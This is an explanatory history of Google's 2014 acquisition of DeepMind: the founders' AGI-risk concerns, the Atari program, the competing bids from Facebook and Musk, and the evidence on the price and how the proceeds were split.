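# Google's 2014 acquisition of DeepMind and the conditions attached to it

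## DeepMind before the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. Besides money, the founders asked for an ethics and safety board with members from outside Google, a ban on military and surveillance use of their technology, and for DeepMind to stay in London and set its own research direction. Neither side has published the contract, so claims about its terms rely on participants, anonymous insiders or a few documents, and these sources do not always agree.

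The requests are hard to understand without knowing that the founders were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The AI programs of 2010 each did one thing, such as recognising photographs or translating text. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman thought that a general system was possible within their lifetimes, and that it would be enormously useful but might be very dangerous.

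### The founders and the risk they saw

Hassabis was born in London in 1976 and at 13 was the second-best chess player of his age in the world. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for the Economist's magazine 1843 that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, Hodson traced Hassabis's interest in AI to those years, when he watched himself improve at chess and wondered whether a computer could learn in the same way. He programmed video games as a teenager, studied computer science at Cambridge, and in 1998 started a games studio, Elixir. Its main project, a political simulation called *Republic*, proved too ambitious and was released in a pared-down form. Hassabis closed the studio in 2005 and began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), on memory and imagination.

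At UCL he met Legg, a New Zealander whose doctoral thesis bore the title *Machine Super Intelligence*. A lecture that Legg gave in 2009 drew Hassabis to him. Legg had already tried to say exactly what a general intelligence would be. With Marcus Hutter, the theorist he had worked under, he proposed a formal measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An agent scores highly only by doing well in many different environments, and a program that can only play chess scores close to zero. Nobody can compute the sum exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*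 (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a version that can be run, and it lists DeepMind as Legg's affiliation.

Suleyman had known Hassabis since their schooldays. His mother was a National Health Service nurse, and he was more interested in social problems than in theories of mind. He later pressed hardest for the ethics and safety board, according to a review on the forum LessWrong of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind.

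Legg left the clearest record of the founders' fears in 2011, when he answered questions about AI risk that Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, had sent to researchers. Assuming no global catastrophe, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity within a year or so of reaching human level, he replied, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

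Legg's reason for trying to build AGI despite those numbers was that safety work had a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, and he thought any abstract analysis of AGI's dangers would be shaky without a concrete understanding of it. This is a fair point about the theory of the day, but it only partly justifies his decision, since researchers can study a design without racing to complete it. Legg also worried that once large companies or governments took the danger seriously, they might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

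Hassabis thought such a race could be avoided if a single project reached AGI without close rivals. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby on Hassabis's belief in this "singleton", which he imagined as an elite group of scientists in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. A lone project has time to be careful, but it also gives all the power to whoever owns it, which is why it mattered so much to people who thought this way who owned DeepMind.

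### Investors, staff and money

Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor, was one of the few rich people who took AGI seriously in 2010, and he funded a yearly conference on the subject, the Singularity Summit. Hodson reported that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly for one minute with Thiel. Hassabis spoke there in August 2010. He told the audience that some researchers had tried to write down all the rules of thought, and that others were trying to copy the brain's wiring cell by cell. He compared the second approach to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Excel works. He proposed copying the brain's software instead, meaning its general methods.

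Legg then introduced Hassabis to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, another review of Mallaby, in the newsletter Millicosm. *Ego, fear and money*, a 2023 New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues, places the meeting at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco townhouse. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, according to Hodson. This must have been only the first round, because the news site Re/code reported in January 2014, as cited in *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for $500 million*, that the company had raised more than $50 million and employed about 50 people.

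Later investors included Solina Chau's Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests for the billionaire Li Ka-shing, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%. Elon Musk, who would later try to stop the sale to Google, took a small stake after telling Hassabis that he planned to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the settlers there. Musk had not thought of that, and according to Metz and colleagues, he invested to be closer to the technology. Thiel's motive was nearly the opposite, since he had told the 2009 summit that his great worry was that the machines would take too long to come.

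The shareholders held different views of the risk, and none of them held the company to a public-interest purpose. They did not yet hold it to a commercial one either. DeepMind had no revenue. Its website named "simulations, e-commerce and games" as applications (Oreskovic and Roumeliotis, 2014, *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*), but the staff on Russell Square mostly did research.

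### The program that played Atari

Much of that research used games. They were "the perfect proving ground for testing out algorithmic ideas," Hassabis recalled in an interview published by Stanford GSB (2026). A game supplies a score and runs faster than real life, and a program can lose thousands of times without hurting anyone. DeepMind chose the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. In December 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) described a program that learned to play seven Atari games from only the screen image, the score, the signal that a game had ended and the list of possible moves.

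The program is a neural network, a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights. Its input is the last four frames it has processed, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each joystick action, it outputs a number called Q, which estimates all the reward that will follow from that action, with later points counting for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally takes a random one to find moves it would otherwise never try. For every step, it stores the screen before, the action, the change in score and the screen after. Training draws 32 stored steps at random and compares the network's estimate for each with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), a better estimate because it includes r, the reward actually received. Here max Q(s′, a′) is the network's highest estimate for the next screen s′ over the possible actions a′, and γ is the discount factor. Training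 then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two figures closer together. The first estimates are worthless, but over 10 million frames the actual rewards improve them, starting with the moves just before scoring and working back to the earlier moves that led there.

Hodson linked this replaying of stored experience to Hassabis's 2010 lecture, which had described the brain replaying the day's events during sleep. The two are similar, but Mnih and colleagues gave a more ordinary reason for the technique. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network learns badly from a run of near-identical examples, so they drew examples from memory at random to break up the run. They credited the idea to a 1993 report on robots.

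Mnih and colleagues compared the program's scores with those of an expert who had practised each game for about two hours. The program won clearly at Breakout (168 points on average against 31) and Pong (20 against −3), and by less at Enduro. It scored only 1,705 at Seaquest, against the expert's 28,010, and about a tenth of the expert's score at Q\*bert. Those two games reward long-term planning, and the program was poor at it. The program nevertheless beat all earlier programs on six of the seven games.

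The system's generality impressed people. The designers used the same network structure and learning method for every game and changed only one setting, for Space Invaders. Legg had told Kruel that one sign human-level AI was close would be a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and "transfer understanding across games". DeepMind had now achieved a modest version of the learning, but not the transfer. Each game needed its own training from scratch, and a network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, points out. Millicosm's *Book Review* overstates the result when it says that DeepMind completed the Atari challenge in December 2013, since success on the standard set of 57 games came in 2020.

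*Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014) says Google bought DeepMind shortly after the demonstration of its Atari program. By Hodson's account, Hassabis had already spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. Anyone who bid because of the Atari program must have known about it before the paper came out.

### Why sell at all?

According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and he had sketched out a plan for the company to design games and spend the proceeds on research. His bestselling game at Bullfrog made the plan credible, but his studio Elixir had struggled to pay for its own games, and DeepMind would have had to pay for AGI research as well.

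The reviews of Mallaby's book describe DeepMind as under growing strain. After a neural network from the University of Toronto won wide attention for recognising images in 2012, Google, Facebook and others began to compete for the few people who understood the method, and salaries climbed. Thiel had stopped investing by the end of 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. London's venture capitalists did not make up for the loss, and Hassabis was spending half his time raising money in California, which he hated. He also wanted more computing power than DeepMind could buy. The LessWrong *Book review* gives this as his main reason for choosing Google, which could credibly promise it.

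The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Fifty million dollars would have supported 50 researchers for some years, but not an attempt to build AGI in competition with Google's own laboratories. In 2017, by Hodson's figures, DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone, roughly six times everything it is reported to have raised before the sale. Having a rich parent company encourages spending, so the figure does not show what an independent DeepMind would have needed. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enormous sums without selling themselves outright, which nobody had done in 2013. The LessWrong review takes them as evidence that independence was possible, though hard. Hassabis refused to speak to Hodson but did speak to Mallaby, so the story of the reluctant fundraiser comes partly from Hassabis himself.

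### What a buyer ordinarily gets

Whoever buys all the shares in a company controls everything it has, because shares carry votes. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, shareholders with a simple majority of the votes can remove a director, whatever agreement the company has made with that director, and those with three quarters can rewrite the articles of association, the company's internal rules. A sole shareholder has all the votes, so it can set the budget, change the research programme, move the office or merge the business into another one.

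Whoever bought DeepMind would also control its intellectual property. The law ordinarily gives an employer the inventions and software that its staff produce in the course of their work, so DeepMind owned its code, patents and trained networks. A new owner would not need to buy these separately, because it would appoint the directors, who could license or transfer the technology to the parent for whatever use it chose, including advertising or weapons.

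The founders' conditions were meant to limit this power, but company law gave them few ways to do so. They could have written a promise into the articles and made it hard to change. But the Act allows even an entrenched article to be changed when all the shareholders agree, and a sole shareholder can make that decision alone. A contract is more secure, provided that someone outside the buyer's control is a party to it and is willing to go to court. If the contract had been between Google and DeepMind alone, Google would have controlled both parties after the sale.

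When a company's shares are sold, its employees' contracts continue because their employer is still the same company, but the employees can resign. This matters most in an acquihire, the purchase of a company mainly to obtain its staff. DeepMind, with 50 researchers and no revenue, looked much like one. Buyers protect themselves with an earn-out, under which founders or staff receive some of the sale proceeds only after staying for an agreed time. An earn-out would weaken the founders' best means of holding Google to its promises after the sale, the threat to resign, because they would lose money by leaving.

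## The contest for DeepMind in 2013

Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind in 2012 and within weeks was describing the company to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk. Musk and Page were old friends, and Musk was a regular guest at Page's home in Palo Alto. The LessWrong *Book review* says Musk bragged to Page about the investment and that this may have been a reason Google decided to buy DeepMind. Musk tried to stop the purchase in the last weeks of 2013.

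DeepMind's founders had meanwhile found that some of their backers would give them only limited support. tianpan.co (2026), a website with a long and not always reliable summary of Mallaby's book, reports that DeepMind wanted to raise $65 million with Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, as the lead investor, the one whose commitment persuades others to join. Luke Nosek, a Founders Fund partner who sat on DeepMind's board, phoned to say that his partners no longer wanted to lead. Suleyman turned to Solina Chau of Horizons Ventures, who put in $13.6 million. Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million.

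The date of this call is uncertain. tianpan.co puts the crisis in late 2013, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026) says Hassabis was still facing it in January 2014, the month of the sale. Both dates are probably too late, since Thiel had lost interest by the end of 2012 and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. If the funding round failed before those negotiations began, the founders entered them knowing they might not be able to pay for the research on their own.

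### Page's approach

Page approached Hassabis in June 2013 at Musk's birthday party in a rented castle, and the two walked in the grounds. According to tianpan.co's retelling, Page said that building the computing infrastructure for AGI would take Hassabis most of his career, with no guarantee of success, and that Google had already built it. "Why don't you take advantage of what I've already created?" he asked.

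This was a good argument for someone who thought that computers and money were the main obstacle. Hassabis thought so, or nearly so. 24/7 Wall St. quotes him as saying that he wanted to "get a shitload of computers and solve intelligence". But the argument ignores who would control AGI, which mattered to the founders because they believed it might be catastrophic in careless hands. If they accepted Google's computers, they still had to consider what Google might do with the result. The ethics and safety board was an attempt to address that concern without giving up the computers.

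Page may not have seen much of a problem. In Isaacson's account, Page and Musk quarrelled at the same birthday party. Musk said that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans and even make them extinct. Page asked why that would matter if the machines were more intelligent and perhaps conscious, and called it the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of being a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk replied that he was pro-human.

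Sources disagree about when this quarrel took place. Isaacson sets it in the Napa Valley in 2013, but Mallaby puts the 2013 party in Tarrytown, New York. Metz and colleagues, writing in the New York Times, place the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party, in the Napa Valley in July 2015. The simplest explanation is that Isaacson confused the two parties. The summary on tianpan.co, which has a castle in the Napa Valley in the autumn, cannot be right either, because Musk's birthday is in June. If the quarrel took place in 2015, it cannot be what turned Musk against the sale, which happened a year and a half earlier.

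Musk could still have known Page's opinions by then. Isaacson says Musk raised the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" during late-night conversations at Page's house, and that Page was dismissive. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI laboratory he co-founded in 2015, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, as reported by 93.5 The Lloyd, Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk added that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "speciesist", which fits a quarrel in 2015 better than one in 2013. Musk was suing over OpenAI's origins and had an interest in making Page sound alarming. But if he is even roughly right, Page, who was DeepMind's champion inside Google, did not share the fear that led the founders to ask for safeguards.

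### Talking about everything except price

In the autumn the founders visited Google. They brought up research budgets and safety but avoided discussing price. Suleyman, who did much of the bargaining, had decided not to open with a valuation, according to tianpan.co. Instead, he asked how much computing power DeepMind would have, how many people it could hire, and how independently it would run.

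Suleyman's approach of discussing conditions and future budgets before price had two advantages. First, once the price is settled, a buyer can treat any further condition as an extra and ask for a discount in return. If the two sides discuss conditions first, the buyer has started to accept them before there is a price to reduce. Second, discussing future budgets changes what is for sale. Google could value fifty researchers to be divided among its product teams at the cost of hiring fifty similar people, but a laboratory with a large budget and a plan lasting decades is harder to price that way. By the time Google's lead negotiator, Don Harrison, proposed a price per researcher, Suleyman and Hassabis had already described DeepMind as a laboratory of that kind.

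For any of this to work, Google had to believe that DeepMind could refuse to sell. Suleyman told Google that DeepMind had the backing of three billionaires, Thiel, Chau and Musk. All three had invested, but they were not ready to pay for ten years of independent research, and Suleyman later admitted that he had been bluffing, according to tianpan.co. DeepMind had just sought $65 million in a funding round and raised less than half of it from all its backers combined, which suggests how big the bluff was. Page could easily have checked the claim with Musk, a friend who sometimes stayed at his house, but nobody at Google seems to have asked him.

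There is little public evidence of how hard the founders had to push for safety. According to Tianpan.co's summary, Hassabis and Suleyman treated an independent ethics board, a ban on military use, and autonomy in London as non-negotiable, and Google agreed to all three. That account reads like the founders' own view of the negotiation after it had succeeded. However, on 26 January 2014, the day the sale became public, two people familiar with the deal told The Information, a technology news site, that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. The founders therefore did not invent the safety demand later, when AI risk had become a respectable subject. The report does not show whether Google resisted or what the founders gave up in exchange.

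Google may have agreed easily to a board to oversee AGI because the promise seemed unlikely to constrain it soon. DeepMind had a program that played seven Atari games, some of them badly. The board would have nothing dangerous to oversee for years, while the researchers would be useful at once. A buyer who thought AGI was close would have had more reason to object.

### Facebook's offer

Facebook was bidding at the same time. Its head of corporate development, Amin Zoufonoun, flew in to open talks, and Suleyman later went to California to negotiate with him. According to tianpan.co, Facebook offered a lower price per share than Google but added large bonuses for the founders to compensate.

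An offer like this sets the founders' interests against those of the other shareholders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the founders hold 30% of a company. One buyer pays $600 million for the shares, so the founders receive $180 million and the other shareholders $420 million. A second buyer also spends $600 million, but pays $450 million for the shares and $150 million in bonuses to the founders. The founders then receive $285 million and the other shareholders $315 million, a shift of $105 million from the other shareholders to the founders.

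This may explain an apparent contradiction in the accounts. The LessWrong *Book review* says that Facebook offered more money than Google, and Hassabis has said the same, even though Facebook offered less for the shares. Both could be true if the bonuses more than made up the difference, or if "more" means more for the founders. Either way, if Hassabis's account is right, he gave up money of his own by choosing Google, which makes his stated reasons easier to believe. Google's higher share price would have given the investors a reason to prefer it even if they cared nothing about AGI.

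In Mallaby's telling, Facebook also dismissed the founders' concerns about governance. Its bid could push up the price, because Google had to worry about losing DeepMind to a richer offer, but it gave the founders no leverage on oversight. Facebook was offering no oversight, so Google could be the better choice on safety by promising any at all, and the founders had no competing draft of an ethics board to show Harrison. Their one remaining threat was to stay independent, and that rested on Suleyman's bluff.

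Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, at Zuckerberg's house in Palo Alto, and meant the evening as a test. According to tianpan.co, Hassabis brought up AI, and Zuckerberg was enthusiastic. Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic when Hassabis moved on to virtual reality, augmented reality and 3D printing. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg saw AI as one promising technology among several, and he wanted a buyer who "really understood why AI would be bigger than all these other things".

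Hassabis seems to have judged Zuckerberg correctly, although a polite host will show interest in whatever his guest brings up. In March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind, Facebook agreed to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets.

A more serious objection is that Hassabis was testing for only one of the things he needed. The dinner could show whether Zuckerberg thought AI was important, but not whether he would be careful with it. Page would have passed easily, because he thought AI was so important that, if Musk's account is right, he did not much mind whether people survived it. An owner with that conviction would suit a scientist who wants decades of funding. But the conviction does not protect against misuse and may increase the risk, because an owner who expects AGI to be the most valuable thing ever made has the strongest reasons to keep control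 of it.

### December

Facebook could also hire the researchers one at a time. In December 2013 it appointed Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and a pioneer of neural networks that recognise images, to run a new AI laboratory. It also announced a partnership with his university for an AI centre that would use the social network's huge store of data, according to the AFP report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Facebook also tried to hire Koray Kavukcuoglu, a designer of DeepMind's Atari program whose doctorate LeCun had supervised.

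He stayed, but the attempt shows how exposed DeepMind was. A buyer would be paying mainly for the staff, so each important researcher who left would make the company worth less. Long negotiations were risky because they gave Facebook and Google more time to approach researchers directly. This must have made the founders keener to finish, which would have weakened their position in negotiating the wording of an oversight agreement.

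Google wanted to know whether the work was sound. In late December Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, inspected DeepMind's code. The Atari paper had made the design and scores public that same month, but the code allowed Dean to judge whether the program was well built, whether other people could extend it, and how much of the result depended on patient adjustment by DeepMind's researchers. The founders took a risk by letting him look, since Google could still have decided not to buy the company after seeing how everything worked. Their agreement suggests that both sides expected to reach a deal.

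### Who ended the talks with Facebook?

The first news reports did not explain why Facebook's talks with DeepMind ended. ETCentric's *Deep Learning* (2014) quotes The Information, which had heard from several people that Facebook was in serious talks with DeepMind late in 2013, and that it was "unclear why talks fell apart". Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* repeated this and added that it was also unclear why DeepMind had preferred Google. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* dated the talks to 2012, which appears to be an error, since no other account places them so early. Some later summaries say that Facebook ended the negotiations, a much stronger claim than the original reporting supports, since either side could have ended talks that "fell apart".

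Mallaby says that Hassabis turned Facebook down, and most of the evidence supports this account. The Information's headline at the time was that Google had beaten Facebook for DeepMind, which is a strange description if Facebook had already lost interest. Tianpan.co also attributes to Zuckerberg a remark that Hassabis had used him to get a better deal from Google. If Zuckerberg did say this, he remembers the contest much as Mallaby describes it.

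The remark also suggests a less flattering story than the one about the dinner. Perhaps Hassabis had more or less settled on Google after the walk in the castle grounds, and kept talking to Facebook because a second bidder was useful. If so, Zuckerberg's answers about 3D printing confirmed a choice he had already made. The two stories are compatible, and Hassabis himself may not know which is closer to the truth.

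A good deal of this history depends on the founders' memories. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and the conversation at the castle and the dinner in Palo Alto are known mainly from Hassabis's account. The account of the bluff comes from Suleyman, who says he played the negotiation rather like a hand of poker. Both men were recalling private conversations from about ten years earlier, and both appear shrewd in their own accounts. Reporters in January 2014, who had their own anonymous sources, confirm the outline but not the motives. Facebook was seriously interested, Google promised an ethics board, and Page led the deal in person, according to Re/code's first report, which Reason's *Google To Buy AI Startup* (2014) quotes. Hassabis is really the only source for why DeepMind chose Google over Facebook, though he seems to have taken less money, which supports his account.

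### Musk's rival bid

Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google was about to buy DeepMind. He and Nosek tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. According to Isaacson, they left a party in Los Angeles for an upstairs closet, where they spoke to Hassabis on Skype for an hour. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," but Hassabis was not persuaded.

Musk (2024) also tells the story in the *Complaint* that began his lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleges that he and Nosek sought funding to buy DeepMind, and that the effort ended in an hour-long call in which they made a last attempt to change Hassabis's mind. The complaint adds very little to Isaacson's article. Several sentences follow the article almost word for word, including its version of the quarrel with Page. The complaint also calls Page chief executive of Alphabet, Google's holding company, in a passage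 about events before 2014, although Alphabet was created only in 2015. Musk's endorsement of Isaacson's account is worth something because he was on the call, but the complaint is not a second source. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby as dating the bid to early 2014. A call around the new year would be consistent with all the accounts.

In one version of Musk's offer, Tesla, his electric car company, or SpaceX, his rocket company, would have absorbed DeepMind. Neither the complaint nor Isaacson's article mentions such a plan; both describe only an effort to raise money. The plan is plausible, because most of Musk's wealth was in shares of those two companies, and either could have paid for DeepMind with its own shares when he did not have the cash. It would also fit his later behaviour, since Isaacson reports that in 2018 Musk tried to persuade OpenAI's Sam Altman that OpenAI should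 become part of Tesla. But that episode might equally have influenced how people remember the 2013 offer, and without a document from that year there is no way to tell.

Tesla would in any case have been an odd choice for Hassabis over Google, which had the computers. Although Tesla's fortunes had improved quickly, it had been close to bankruptcy nine months earlier, in March 2013, when Musk reportedly asked Page to have Google buy it for $6 billion and spend another $5 billion on its factories.

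No term sheet from Musk and Nosek came before DeepMind's board, according to tianpan.co. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the binding contract, so the directors had no price or conditions to compare with Google's. The LessWrong *Book review* criticizes Mallaby for hardly explaining why DeepMind rejected Musk, and notes that other sources disagree about which bidder promised more autonomy. Money alone may explain the rejection. Nosek's partners had refused to lead a $65 million round. Outbidding Google would have taken several times that, and the new owners would then have needed to buy the computers that Google already had.

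Musk was certainly worried about safety and bothered by losing DeepMind, but these records do not show that he would have accepted limits on himself as its owner, which might have forced Google to promise more. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, testified at the 2026 trial that Musk talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years, according to AIChief. In an email shown as an exhibit, which PC Gamer quotes, Musk complained that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight to DeepMind/Google". As far as anyone has documented, he proposed only to replace one owner with another. He objected on the Skype call to Larry Page having control, and his complaint does not describe an outside board, a ban on weapons or any other rule that would have bound DeepMind's new owner.

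## What Google paid

Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind but declined to give the price, and no official figure has appeared since. Published figures range from $400 million to about $660 million. Exchange rates explain some of the difference, but more of it probably comes from what each source counted as part of the price.

### The published figures

The first reported price, $400 million, was also the lowest. *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M* (Gannes, 2014) broke the news in Re/code, which did not disclose its source for the figure, as Oreskovic and Roumeliotis pointed out. Three hours later The Information reported "more than $500 million". The British press gave the price in pounds, with City A.M. publishing *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* the next day and The Guardian still giving "a reported £400m" in January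 2017. Hodson wrote $600 million in 2019, and Mallaby's book gives $650 million.

On 27 January 2014 Mobile Marketing Magazine converted $500 million to £302 million, a rate of about $1.66 to the pound. At that rate the British figure of £400 million was $662 million, nearly the same as Mallaby's. *Google adding to UK DeepMind Acquisition* (Tobe, 2014) gave $643 million that October. This is probably also the British figure, because the pound had fallen to about $1.61 by then, which made £400 million worth almost exactly that much.

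Mallaby spoke to people on both sides of the negotiation and arrived at nearly the same total as the £400 million in the British papers. Unless he took his figure from old press reports, the papers were about right, whether through a good source or by luck. Their figure could have started as a slip by someone who copied Re/code's $400 million, worth about £242 million, and changed the currency sign. City A.M. also called Thiel's Founders Fund a small investor when it was the largest single shareholder, so its reporter was not working from the company's records.

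Re/code, The Information and Hodson all gave their figures in dollars, so currency cannot explain why they disagree. Deal costs cannot explain it either. Lawyers and bankers might take a few per cent of a sale this size, perhaps $10 million or $20 million, but Re/code's and Mallaby's figures differ by $250 million.

### Google's accounts

DeepMind's own accounts do not help establish the price. The buyer of a company pays its shareholders, so the money does not pass through the company. DeepMind was also small enough at the time to file only abbreviated, unaudited accounts.

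Google's filings are more useful, although they never name DeepMind. In the accounts it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for January to March, Google (2014) reported a combined cost of about $483 million in cash for all its acquisitions except Nest, a maker of thermostats. The sale of DeepMind almost certainly falls within that quarter. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, an entry in the British company register, shows that all six directors, including the three founders, resigned on 24 January 2014. Three new directors joined that day, two of them with addresses at Google's offices. If the purchase closed in that quarter, Google cannot have recorded a price of more than about $483 million for DeepMind.

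A payment in Google shares might seem to fill the gap, but the accounts leave no room for one. Google broke the $483 million down into what it had bought:

$50m cash + $33m intangible assets + $404m goodwill − $4m net liabilities = $483m

If Google had paid partly in shares, the total value of the items it bought would have exceeded the cash it spent.

The annual report also suggests that Google recorded a price below $650 million for DeepMind. Google named Dropcam, a camera company that cost $517 million, and Skybox, a satellite company that cost $478 million, but included DeepMind among unnamed purchases that totaled $1,466 million for the year. A company doesn't have to name acquisitions in order of size, but it would be strange to name those two and omit one recorded at $650 million.

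The higher press figures are therefore either wrong or include money that Google did not book as part of the price. Retention pay is the obvious candidate. Under US accounting rules, if a seller would forfeit a payment by leaving the job, the buyer must treat that payment as wages and spread it over the years of work. Journalists who ask what a deal was worth usually hear a total that includes those wages.

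The numbers fit this explanation well. The three founders together held 30.7% of the shares. If the whole deal was worth $650 million and the founders had to stay to collect their part, about $200 million would have counted as wages and $450 million as the purchase price. That is below the $483 million ceiling and leaves a little for the other companies Google bought that quarter. Nobody has confirmed that Google arranged the payments this way, and Re/code's $400 million also fits under the ceiling without this assumption. But a total of $600 million to $650 million, with a large part conditional on staying, agrees with more of the evidence than any other reading.

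### A price per scientist

Buyers usually value a company by its profits or sales, but DeepMind had neither. According to Mallaby, Don Harrison instead estimated that it had 30 to 40 scientists worth having, at about $10 million each, which gave a value of $300 million to $400 million. DeepMind asked for roughly twice as much. Google paid $650 million, which works out to about $16 million per scientist for 40 scientists or about $22 million for 30.

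The top of Harrison's range is the same as Re/code's figure. Another possible explanation for the low number is that Re/code's source knew about Google's early valuation but not the final one.

Pricing by the head has some logic, since the cost of hiring the same people individually sets a sensible limit on what to pay for them all at once. But forty people who have already learned to work together are worth more than forty strangers, and buying them all also kept Facebook from getting them. Harrison's method could not account for either advantage, which may be why DeepMind was able to negotiate a price so far above his first figure.

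The price also appears to have included nothing for the possibility that DeepMind would build AGI. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of owning something worth $10 trillion has an expected value of $1 billion, more than anybody offered. Negotiators have good reason to ignore such calculations, because a tiny probability of a huge payoff can justify any price. But the founders took the possibility of AGI seriously, which is why they wanted an ethics and safety board.

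The accounts also suggest that Google was paying for DeepMind's staff. Of the $483 million, Google assigned only $33 million to intangible assets such as patents and software, and $404 million to goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot attach to a particular asset. Accounting rules do not let a buyer list staff as an asset, so their value ends up in goodwill. DeepMind probably accounted for most of the $483 million. If so, Google valued the code and patents, including the Atari program, at less than a tenth of what it paid.

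### Who received the money

The best evidence of how the proceeds were divided is a list of shareholders that DeepMind had filed with the British register. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a reprint of a Business Insider article, reports the holdings from that list. The table uses them to estimate shareholders' proceeds at the lowest reported price and at Hodson's $600 million, assuming that every share earned the same amount.

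| Holder | Shares | Stake | At $400m | At $600m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $109m | $164m |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $84m | $126m |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $21m | $32m |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $18m | $27m |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $12m | $18m |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.3m | $0.5m |

Hinton, the Toronto professor whose students had built the image-recognition network of 2012, was working part-time for Google by the time of the sale. Pulse's headline is a little misleading, because Thiel's fund owned more than any one founder but less than the three combined. A DeepMind spokesperson also told Business Insider that the founders had always held a majority on the board.

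The real payments may have differed from those in the table. Companies House received notice on 19 December 2013, a month before the sale, that DeepMind had changed the rights attached to some of its shares, and shares with different rights can earn different amounts. Staff options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed low price, would also change the payments. Employees use their options when a company is sold, so the money is divided among more shares. If options added a tenth to the number of shares, Founders Fund would receive about $149 million of a $600 million sale instead of $164 million.

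Hodson reported that Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000%, which is believable only for the first investment. A 5,000% gain would turn Founders Fund's original £1.4 million into £71 million, or about $118 million at the time, equal to a stake of just under 20% in a company sold for $600 million. Founders Fund had 27.4%, having bought more shares in later rounds and paid far more for them, so its overall return was much lower. It invested $9.2 million in the last round alone, about four times its original investment, and its $164 million from the sale was about 14 times the total of those two investments.

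Musk, who had put in $5 million, got back between two and four times as much from a sale he had tried to stop.

Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock was "probably worth around £100m". A fifth of $600 million was only about £76 million at the exchange rate of January 2014. By 2019 the pound had fallen, and the same dollars were worth about £95 million, so Hodson may have used the 2019 rate. Options, or a rise in the value of any Google stock Hassabis received, could also explain the difference.

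Tallinn, whose fund held about 1%, told The Guardian that Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms", but added that he had not been privy to the negotiations. The claim is slightly odd coming from an outside shareholder, since Facebook offered a lower price per share. Tallinn was probably repeating what the founders had told him, and it was true for them once Facebook's bonuses were included.

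### Staying to be paid

Hodson wrote in March 2019 that the founders and early employees were approaching the end of their earn-out. The original period was therefore about five years, longer than the two to four years more usual at technology companies. A source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back the founders' earn-outs by two years, to about 2021. An employer cannot ordinarily extend such an agreement alone, so the founders presumably consented, and perhaps received something in return.

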